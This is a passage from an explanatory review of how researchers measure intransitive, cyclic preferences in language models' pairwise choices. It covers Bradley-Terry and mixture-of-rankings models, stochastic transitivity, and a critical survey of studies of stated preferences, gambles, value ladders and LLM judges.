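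*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) extends Slater's approach to ties. Its score is the smallest number of results that would have to change to produce a ranking in which items may share a place. A judge that called every pair equal would correctly score zero, since indifference between all the options is consistent. Because the score is a count, it also tends to grow with the number of items.

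### Weighing violations by cost

All these measures treat a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. That can be misleading, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. One remedy is to weight each arrow and look for the reversals with the smallest total weight, the version of the problem that Song and colleagues study.

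In the earlier cycle of three tasks, the winners took 80, 70 and 60 answers out of 100. Changing 11 answers would reverse the narrowest result and turn the cycle into a ranking, while reversing either of the others would take at least 21. A cycle in which every winner took 95 answers out of 100 would have the same Slater index of 1, but breaking it would take 46 changes, so it would be much harder to dismiss as a near-tie.

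Economists have also measured violations in money. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) explains the money pump index, which is the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting a cycle. In one example, a shopper spends $11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, the shopper spends $9 on the second basket when the first would have cost $7. The shopper passed up savings of $3 and $2 while spending $20 in total, so the index for this cycle is 25 percent. Computing the average index over every cycle in a long shopping record is NP-hard, and Kader estimates it by sampling.

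The index needs prices and budgets, which most forced-choice studies of language models don't have. A model's choice of a kayak over a car doesn't show how much it would give up to get the kayak. A researcher could add payments to the options, but that would change the question the model is answering.

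## Telling random choice, several rankings and real cycles apart

A model with a fixed ranking can still produce cycles, because its answers vary. Suppose it ranks the program first, the contract second and the poem third, and picks the higher-ranked task in any pair 80 percent of the time. A researcher asks about each pair once. If the model picks the program over the contract and the contract over the poem, but slips and picks the poem over the program, the answers form a cycle. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent. The opposite cycle requires slips in the other two pairs, and its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 percent. The total chance of a cyclic triad is therefore 16 percent.

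*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives a formula for the average number of cyclic triads under any set of win probabilities. When every pair follows a single ranking with the same probability p, each triad has a p(1 − p) chance of being cyclic. That chance is 25 percent for coin tosses, 9 percent when p is 0.9, and 1 percent when p is 0.99. A cycle rate of 10 percent can therefore result from just a ranking and an error rate of about 11 percent.

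A rate of 25 percent also does not mean that the choices were random. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a large set of items in three equal groups that behave like rock, paper and scissors. Every rock beats every pair of scissors, every pair of scissors beats every paper, and every paper beats every rock, but a coin toss decides any comparison within a group. A random triad has a 2 in 9 chance of containing one item from each group, and is then always cyclic. It has a 1 in 9 chance of coming from a single group, and is then cyclic a quarter of the time. Triads with two items from one group and one from another are never cyclic. The total is 2/9 + 1/36, or exactly 25 percent.

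The direction of the cycles isn't decisive either. In the example with 80 percent accuracy, one direction is four times as common as the other. Some economists have treated such an imbalance as support for regret theory, a theory of choice under risk that predicts cycles in one direction. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, argues that the theory can pass this test even when the predicted cycle is extremely rare, as long as the reverse cycle is rarer. It also cites earlier work showing that a ranking plus errors can produce one direction more often than the other.

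### The Bradley-Terry model

Assuming the same accuracy for every pair is unrealistic, because a language model is surely less likely to confuse its first and last choices than two adjacent ones. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each item a positive strength. The probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item with strength 4 beats an item with strength 1 in four out of five answers on average. An item's score is the logarithm of its strength.

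In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess organisations still use the closely related Elo rating, and developers use the Bradley-Terry model when training language models.

Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a ranking. If the program beats the contract with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. If the contract beats the poem with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. The program should then beat the poem at odds of 28 to 3, a probability of 0.90. The first set of results in this report, with 80, 70 and 90 answers out of 100, therefore fits the model almost perfectly.

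If both neighbouring pairs have a win probability of 0.8, the strengths are 16, 4 and 1, and the first item beats the last with a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. The two possible cycles then have these probabilities:

0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17 = 0.0376

0.2 × 0.2 × 16/17 = 0.0376

In a Bradley-Terry model where neighbouring items are ordered correctly with probability 0.8, three adjacent items form a cycle 7.5 percent of the time, less than half the rate when every pair has an accuracy of 0.8. The gap is far wider in large sets. With fifty items, equal accuracy gives an average of 3,136 cyclic triads, while Bradley-Terry gives about seven, because nearly all triads contain items too far apart to confuse.

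It is no coincidence that the two directions are equally likely. For items with strengths a, b and c, the probabilities are:

one direction: a/(a + b) × b/(b + c) × c/(c + a)

the other: b/(a + b) × c/(b + c) × a/(c + a)

The products for the two directions are equal because both have abc in the numerator and the same three sums in the denominator. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the product rule and show that the Bradley-Terry model can be derived from it. A clear imbalance between the directions is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry, but not against a ranking.

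Fitted Bradley-Terry scores can't reveal a cycle. Suppose each task in a cycle beats the next in 80 answers out of 100. Every task then has 100 wins and 100 losses, so the fit gives them equal strengths and predicts a win probability of one half for every pair. A model that chose at random would get the same scores. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the fitted strengths depend only on the win totals, which stay the same if the cycle is reversed.

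### Asking more than once

Repeating each comparison separates a noisy ranking from a cycle. The table shows the chance of a cyclic triad when a researcher bases each arrow on one answer and on the majority of 11 independent answers.

| How the model chooses | One answer per pair | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% |
| One ranking, followed with probability 0.8 in every pair | 16% | 1.2% |
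| Bradley-Terry, with neighbours at 0.8 | 7.5% | under 0.1% |
| Condorcet's three rankings, one drawn at random for each answer | 33% | 68% |
| A cycle, with every arrow at 0.8 | 52% | 97% |

Cycles caused by a noisy ranking almost disappear with repetition. Those from coin tosses don't, but their counts are close to even. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. In the fourth row, the model always follows a ranking but may use a different one for each answer. Each task then beats the next two thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's electorate, so more answers only make the cycle clearer. In the last row, the model has no ranking at any moment. Telling these two cases apart depends on how large the win probabilities are.

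### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity is transitivity stated in terms of win probabilities, where P(xy) is the probability that x beats y. If P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least one half, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(xz) to be at least one half too, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of P(xy) and P(yz).

If the program beats the contract with probability 0.8 and the contract beats the poem with probability 0.7, the weak form requires the program to beat the poem with probability at least 0.5, and the strong form requires at least 0.8. Ties aside, weak transitivity holds exactly when a graph of the true win probabilities has no cycles. Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong form because it multiplies the odds along the chain, and the product of two odds that are each at least 1 to 1 is at least as large as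 either.

A model can violate strong transitivity without being confused. Suppose it chooses $10,001 over $10,000 99 percent of the time, and chooses either sum over a car 55 percent of the time. Strong transitivity requires it to choose $10,001 over the car at least 99 percent of the time, which would be absurd. The 55 percent reflects uncertainty about the car's value, not about whether more money is better.

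In general, two options can be close in value and still easy to compare. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* describes an equivalent form of strong transitivity: if one option does better than another against one rival, it must do better against every rival. It also cites a review that found little evidence that people violate weak transitivity but plenty that they violate the strong form. A language model that violates the strong form is therefore not unusual by human standards.

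Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, make a similar distinction. They divide preferences into a linear part, which comes from one score per item, and a cyclic part. Suppose x scores one point more than y, and y one point more than z, so x leads z by two. A cyclic part of size c adds c to x's lead over y, to y's lead over z, and to z's lead over x, which reduces x's lead over z to 2 − c. When c is 1, no set of scores reproduces all three leads, but the preferences still follow the ranking x, y, z. A cycle appears only when c is more than 2. Singh and Davidov conclude that preferences that don't fit one score per item are likely, but not certain, to be intransitive.

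Weak transitivity is hard to test because chance alone can produce cycles. If a model follows its ranking with a probability of 0.55 in every pair, the majorities of 11 answers per pair form a cycle among three options about 23 percent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues also warn that standard significance tests give wrong results for this kind of condition. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's gambling experiment in 1985 with a suitable test, only one of his students' violations of weak transitivity remained significant.

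### Mixtures of rankings

In a mixture of rankings, each answer follows one of several complete rankings, drawn at random. The probability that x beats y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. There is no other noise, but a mixture can include rare rankings that act like errors.

A mixture can produce a majority cycle, but only up to a limit. Take the three arrows x to y, y to z, and z to x. Any ranking agrees with at most two of them, since agreeing with all three would make it a cycle. An average over rankings can't agree with more than two either, so P(xy) + P(yz) + P(zx) is at most 2. Since P(zx) equals 1 − P(xz), this is the same as:

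P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

If choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three win probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2, however the items are labelled. This is the triangle inequality. When the three probabilities are equal, a mixture can explain them only up to two thirds each. A cycle with all three at 0.8 has a total of 2.4, so no mixture of rankings could have produced it.

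The triangle inequality and weak transitivity are independent conditions, as these examples show.

| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | no | no | no |

In the third row, x always beats y and y always beats z, so every ranking in a mixture would have to put x above y and y above z. Then x would always beat z, but it does so only half the time. Weak transitivity still holds because it only requires x to beat z at least half the time. In the fourth row, each item beats the next with probability 0.6, which is a majority cycle. A mixture produces this cycle if each of Condorcet's three rankings has probability 4/15 and each of their reverses has probability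 1/15. Wasson and colleagues use both examples to show that a model can pass either test while failing the other.

Regenwetter and colleagues make the same point with a second academic adviser. He chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, and he looks more rational than the colleague whose choices formed a cycle. But he can't always be picking the place closest to whichever classroom he is teaching in, because he would then choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time.

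A test with only three items is easy to pass. If the three win probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, they would satisfy weak transitivity 75 percent of the time, fit a mixture of rankings 67 percent of the time, and satisfy strong transitivity 25 percent of the time. Larger sets give a stricter test but are harder to check. For up to five items, the triangle inequalities are sufficient to show that the probabilities fit a mixture of rankings. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, a full list of the conditions for such a mixture has 910 inequalities for six items, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight.

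Wasson and colleagues avoided the list by having a computer check whether any weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings of their seven moral principles matched the model's win probabilities. Across five language models, 36 of 60 sets of choices satisfied weak transitivity, but only 13 satisfied the mixture condition. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had earlier applied Bayesian versions of both tests to models choosing between gambles.

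An average of several mixtures is always a mixture, so pooling prompts can't make a model fail the mixture test, but it can make a model pass. With weak transitivity, pooling can make a model pass or fail. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which one set of choices has win probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for xy, yz and xz, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

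Passing the mixture test doesn't identify a model's rankings, or even show that it has any. If a model follows one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half, every win probability is one half. The same is true of a model that answers by coin toss, and of one that always has cyclic preferences but whose cycle runs in each direction half the time. Win probabilities for separate pairs can't be used to distinguish these models, because they don't show which answers came from the same ranking.

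### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Researchers use "random utility model" in two senses, which can make their results appear to conflict. In the narrow sense, which Chawla and colleagues use, each item has one fixed score. For each choice, the chooser adds independent random noise to both scores, drawn from the same distribution for every item, and picks the item with the higher total. Bradley-Terry is one such model, and all of them imply strong transitivity.

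In the broad sense, the utilities themselves are random and can depend on each other in any way, as long as no two are ever equal. In the example with the car, the values of $10,000 and $10,001 would rise and fall together. Each draw of the utilities ranks the items, so the model is a mixture of rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* credits Block and Marschak (1960) with proving that random utilities of this kind and mixtures of rankings are equivalent. Wasson and colleagues call this the general random utility model. The model implies the triangle inequality, but neither weak nor strong transitivity.

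A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out only the narrow kind of random utility model. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose instead is still a random utility model in the broad sense.

### Testing seven models for a single set of scores

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from OLMo 3 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, to Qwen 3.6 35B. These models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

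The tasks were the jokes, car dilemma and city populations described earlier, plus a fourth in which the model chose which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues wrote four prompts per task, using two wordings of the question, each with and without a role such as a professional comedian. They showed every pair in both orders under each prompt, giving eight conditions, and asked about each pair the same number of times in each condition.

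Their statistic, the strong-transitivity deficit, measures how far the choices fall short of strong transitivity. They order the items by average win probability against all the others. For each triad x, y and z in that order, they subtract P(xz) from the larger of P(xy) and P(yz), and count negative results as zero. If P(xy) is 0.8 and P(yz) is 0.7, the deficit is 0.2 when P(xz) is 0.6 and zero when P(xz) is 0.9. The statistic is the average over all triads.

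Even a model that obeyed strong transitivity would have some deficit, because sampling error moves the estimates in both directions and the statistic counts only the shortfalls. To estimate how much to expect, Chawla and colleagues plot each pair's win probability against the gap between the two items' average win probabilities. They fit the best curve that never falls as the gap widens, then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from it. The curve has no other required shape, so the test doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. It does use an item's average win probability in place of its score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

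The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. Some violations were cycles. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Different prompts might have produced different rankings, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight conditions. The deficit was significantly larger than its simulated average, at the 5 percent level, in every condition they tabulate. The size of the excess varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B in the car dilemma, the median excess across conditions was 0.092, so the win probabilities fell short by about 9 percentage points more per triad than sampling error would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median was a negligible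 0.0002. The table has no result for that model on half-lives.

Fixing the prompt rules out pooling over prompts as the explanation, but position bias is still possible even with the order fixed. In each condition, the item that came earlier in the researchers' list always appeared in the same position, so a model that favoured that position would favour earlier items throughout.

A bias toward the first option can break strong transitivity when items always appear in the same order, even if each item has one score. Suppose a model's scores imply that the program beats the contract with probability 0.65, the contract beats the poem with probability 0.65, and the program beats the poem with probability 0.77. The model also has a mild bias: it picks the first of two equally good options 62 percent of the time. If each pair is shown in the order poem, program, contract, the three probabilities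 become 0.75, 0.52 and 0.67. Strong transitivity fails because it requires the last probability to be at least 0.75.

Averaging the two orders would remove this effect if the bias were the same for every pair. Chawla and colleagues describe an order-averaged version of the data, but for this check they tabulate the results from the eight separate conditions. A test that fixed the prompt and averaged the orders would be more convincing than either the pooled test or the one they report.

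### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the inconsistencies come from several rankings inside one model. They argue that this is plausible because language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. They test the idea with a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. In this mixture, each answer comes from one randomly drawn component, which has its own scores and its own share of coin-toss answers.

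Chawla and colleagues summarise each fit by an effective number of components, which takes account of how evenly the answers are divided among them. It is 1 if one component produces all the answers and 2 if two components produce half each. Human answers to the car dilemma split into components with shares of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which gives 2.57. The table shows their figures for the language models. An asterisk marks fits they flag as unreliable because the estimation didn't settle properly.

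| Model | Car dilemma | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

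In the car dilemma, some components are easy to interpret. The largest human component ranks children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The next largest favors doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). The components of the older Gemma 3 12B resemble neither human component. One ranks a pregnant woman high but a child in a stroller low, which doesn't look like a coherent moral view.

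The factual tasks suggest that a component need not represent a value. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the nineteenth largest US city, third in two components with a combined share of 41 percent, and forty-first in its main component. Qwen 2.5 14B has the same problem with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral and aesthetic tasks. But the fit looks the same in both cases, and we know the city rankings are mistakes only because there is a correct answer. Some of the components in the car dilemma could also be confusion.

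A mixture has many more parameters than a single Bradley-Terry model, so it usually fits the same data better. To check whether the improvement was real, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, hid all the answers for one group at a time, and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without coin-toss answers. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemma.

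For jokes and city populations, the gains were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the models had close to one component on those tasks, but they also report counts of 3.12 and 3.49 for jokes and 4.86 for cities. A high component count therefore isn't good evidence of several rankings unless prediction also improves. The highest counts are also close to the limit of five. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered scores less accurately when there were five components, especially for the smaller components.

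The opposite problem occurred in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, where the fit settled on a single component even though the strong-transitivity test had rejected a single set of scores. These included OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the median excess deficit was 0.077, among the largest in the study. Several rankings don't explain the violations in these eight cases, but position bias within the fixed-order conditions might.

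The mixture also doesn't account for which prompt and option order produced each answer. If a language model had one stable ranking when playing a comedian and another when given no role, the fit could produce two components, even though the model never changed its ranking under the same prompt. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture could be extended to include the order of the options. They also note that nothing outside the choices, such as the models' written reasoning, confirms that the components exist, and that correlated noise, like the shared uncertainty about money and a car, can look the same as several rankings.

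The prediction test doesn't include a model that allows real cycles, such as one with the cyclic part that Singh and Davidov describe. It therefore shows that one set of scores is often not enough, but not that several rankings are the reason. The triangle inequality would be a more direct test, because three win probabilities around a cycle that reliably add up to more than 2 would rule out every mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues collected the answers needed for this test but don't report it.

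## How often language models produce cycles

In the best-known study of models' stated preferences, the most capable models have cycle rates below 1 percent. Other published failure rates range from zero to 90 percent, largely because researchers count different things as failures.

### Stated preferences and model scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on their 500 items. They sampled triads at random from each model's preference graph and calculated the share that were cyclic. This share fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was below 1 percent for the largest models. They oversampled pairs that were nearly tied, so the rate over all pairs may be lower still.

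They also fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each item's utility varies from one choice to the next around a fixed average. The model predicts that the item with the higher average will win more than half the time, so its predicted winners always form a ranking. Unlike Bradley-Terry, it lets some items' utilities vary more than others', so it can describe the earlier example of $10,001, $10,000 and a car, because the car's utility can vary much more than the money's.

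Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit by using it to predict the winners of comparisons they had left out. Its accuracy rose with model scale, as one would expect if cycles were becoming rarer. Every cyclic triad contains at least one arrow that points against the fitted ranking, and in a complete graph of n items each arrow belongs to n − 2 triads. The cycle rate is therefore at most three times the share of arrows that point against the ranking. If the ranking matches 99 percent of arrows, at most 3 percent of triads are cyclic.

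But cycles could also become rarer just because larger models answer less randomly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' win probabilities were further from one half. Suppose a model follows a single ranking, and a researcher takes the majority of ten answers per pair and drops the ties. If the model picks the higher-ranked item 60 percent of the time in every pair, that item will win about 79 percent of the untied pairs, and about 16 percent of triads with no tied pairs will be cyclic. If the model follows the same ranking but picks the higher-ranked item 90 percent of the time, almost none will be.

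### Tasks that the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues, who made each model do the task it chose, found a similar trend in 20 newer models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores.

Most of the 200 questions came from the website Quora. On these, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. Replacing the capability index with six other measures, including release date and scores on a science test, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82, so the trend doesn't depend on one measure of capability.

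They also used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, with 20 from each of nine industry sectors. Pairing these tasks the same way as the questions gives 720 comparisons and 1,680 complete triads. The six other measures again gave negative correlations, between −0.41 and −0.63.

Position bias explains part of both trends. Wang and colleagues compare each pair once, with the two options in random order, so a strong bias can override a real preference. A model that would follow its ranking 90 percent of the time in every pair without position bias would have a cycle rate of 9 percent. A bias of about 3 to 1 would raise this rate to 12.5 percent. A bias of 257 to 1, which Llama 3.3 70B had on the professional tasks, would raise it to almost exactly the 25 percent that coin tosses produce.

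Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was above roughly 3 to 1. On the questions, this removed six models, all of which answer without reasoning first. The correlation weakened to −0.60 but remained significant, while the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation across the 13 remaining models was −0.25 (p = 0.42). With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about −0.55 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so the analysis could easily have missed a real trend. Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the original result.

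Differences in decisiveness also complicate the comparison of cycle rates here. More capable models had stronger preferences even after a correction for position bias, and when each pair is asked only once, random errors can produce cycles. A model that follows one ranking 70 percent of the time in every pair will produce cycles in 21 percent of sets of three options.

### Gambles and investments

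Gambles are easier to compare than kayaks and world poverty, because each gamble has only a prize and a chance of winning it. Song and colleagues used gambles to test ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Five were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which were trained further to follow instructions.

Each model chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five. Three of the sets came from Tversky's experiments. Song and colleagues wrote the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a plain number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign, which made six formats. Each model answered every pair 20 times in each format, 10 times in each order, for a total of 60,000 choices.

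Song and colleagues tested whether models' choices were transitive but don't report a cycle rate. For each combination of model, gamble set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, each comparing how well two hypotheses predict the same data. The first compared a hypothesis that allows only win probabilities satisfying weak stochastic transitivity with one that allows any win probabilities. The second tested a mixture of rankings in the same way. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity.

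All 11 cases came from chat or instruct models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question used percentages and dollar signs, so the format may matter, though 11 cases are too few to be sure.

The base models' choices consistently favoured a mixture of rankings, but this doesn't show that base models are more rational. One would expect the same result if they had weak preferences or mostly chose by position. For example, a model that always picked the first gamble would split every pair 10 to 10 across the two orders. Even splits lie well inside the range that a mixture of rankings allows, so they would count as strong evidence for a mixture. The result for weak transitivity would be inconclusive.

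In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, giving each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They corrected for position bias by combining the answers from both orders. Their transitivity index is the share of scored triads in which the third result agrees with the first two. The index was 1 for four models, including GPT-4o, at least 0.957 for another seven, and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

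Haiku's failure rate of 14.3 percent covers only triads whose first two results form a chain, so it isn't the cycle rate across all triads. The equivalent cycle rate is about 5 percent if the researchers listed the portfolios in an order unrelated to Haiku's ranking, and could be as high as 14 percent if their order matched it. Some of the failures may also be sampling error, because the researchers estimated Haiku's win probabilities from repeated answers.

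The models probably produced few cycles because they evaluated the portfolios in a simple way. For the seven open-weight models, expected return minus a penalty for risk explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in preference strength. A model that applied such a formula exactly would never produce a cycle.

### When one comparison has an obvious answer

An ordinary cycle doesn't show which of the three choices is wrong. A test can reveal more if one of the comparisons has an obvious answer. For example, a model that picks $10,000 over a car but the car over $10,001 has made a mistake no matter how much it values the car.

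Models usually choose correctly when one option is better in every respect. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured it every time. A harder test is whether an improved option does at least as well as the original against an unrelated option.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran this test on 16 model configurations, including several models with reasoning switched on and off. They took 100 items from Mazeika and colleagues and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a "value ladder" with seven steps. The steps differ in quality, not quantity, so no ladder compares saving more lives with saving fewer. In an example from MINT Lab's online presentation of the study, the original item is a person being happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint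 flicker of contentment, and the highest is the most intense happiness of the person's life.

Models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 percent of the time on average. Ajavi and colleagues then had the models compare every step with 30 fixed items, ten times in each order. For each configuration, this took about 420,000 answers and produced 3,000 curves. Each curve shows how often the seven steps of one ladder beat one fixed item. On average, only 59.5 percent of the curves never fell as the steps improved. The highest share was 80.1 percent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

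A falling curve doesn't have to contain a cycle, although Ajavi and colleagues describe these failures as intransitive preferences. Suppose a model prefers a better version of an item to the original, but chooses the original over a car 90 percent of the time and the better version over the car only 85 percent of the time. The curve falls, yet the three options still form a ranking. Any fall violates strong stochastic transitivity, provided the model prefers the better version when comparing the two versions directly. It violates weak stochastic transitivity, and produces a cycle, only if the model chooses the car over the better version more often than not.

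The test is also strict because a curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, an average pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that a curve fell at about 8 percent of steps. Seven different numbers in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing.

A model can also pass by picking the fixed item every time, however much the other item improves, because a flat curve counts as a success. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the flattest average curves. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. This could be sensible, since some of the alternatives may matter more than any amount of happiness that lasts ten minutes. But a high score isn't necessarily evidence of finely ordered values.

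The base version of GLM-4.5 had the opposite problem. It scored 10.1 percent, even though 87.4 percent of its curves had a significant trend. Ajavi and colleagues read its win probabilities directly from the model, so even a tiny fall in them counted. For the other models, they tallied answer letters at temperature 0, where repeated answers are usually the same and small differences often disappear.

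Some drops may come from the wording. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator, its chance of choosing happiness dropped from the third step to the fourth and from the sixth to the seventh. The fourth step is the original item, which is a short sentence, while the steps on either side are long and detailed. A bias towards detailed descriptions could cause the first drop even if the model's preferences about happiness were consistent.

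Ajavi and colleagues argue that random error can't explain the failures, because it would affect all subjects equally. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 percent on items about life and species, but 38 percent on personal freedom. This argument isn't convincing on its own, because random error has the greatest effect when two options are close in value, and some subjects may contain more close comparisons than others.

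The scores don't rise steadily with model size. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and gave smaller gains to Opus 4.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't make models more coherent, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues. But the two results are compatible, because larger models could produce fewer cycles without having smoother curves.

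### Models as judges of text

When a model judges other models' answers, it compares long texts, many of which are almost equally good. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges and averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of presenting the answers.

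For each instruction in the benchmark, the judge compared answers from three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 3.98 percent of instructions when all three clearly differed in quality, and on 8.45 percent when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21 to 23 percent of instructions however large the differences were, close to the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions.

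Some of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive preferences occurred on instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same in both presentation orders, so position bias wasn't the only cause. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced its position bias but made intransitive preferences more common. Liu and colleagues also saw an increase when Mistral-7B reasoned first. In the ladder study, however, reasoning improved most scores. That study used newer models, some of them trained to reason, which might explain the difference.

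Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to compare 20 models in every possible pair. Its intransitive verdicts largely cancelled out when they averaged over all instructions, and the overall win rates contained no cycles. The ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. When they ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, only 20 percent of models kept the same place throughout.

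Rankings can change with the baseline even when there is no cycle. Suppose model A beats model B 55 percent of the time, A beats C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 70 percent of the time. These results fit the ranking A, B, C, but if C is the baseline, B scores higher than A. The ranking is the same for every baseline only if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the same condition that a falling ladder curve violates. The 20 percent figure makes the rankings look somewhat less stable than they are, because when one model moves several places, every model it passes also changes position.

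In *ELSPR*, Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure of 67.96 percent for Qwen2.5-Max as a judge. This is the share of items that belong to a loop, with ties counted as arrows in both directions, so it can be high even when cyclic triads are very rare. Gupta and Kumar counted cyclic triads among summaries and found rates of 0.8 to 4.1 percent for three of their judges. There is no reason to think Qwen2.5-Max is many times less consistent than those models.

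### Why the rates differ

The results are easier to compare alongside what a model would score if it chose by tossing a coin.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Result | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A cyclic triad | Under 1% for the largest models | 25% |
| Buchanan and Foster | A third result that contradicts a chain | 0% to 14.3% | 50% |
| Ajavi and colleagues | Any fall in a seven-step curve | 19.9% to 89.9% | Nearly 100% |
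| Xu and colleagues | Intransitive preferences on one instruction | 4.0% to 22.9% | About 25% |
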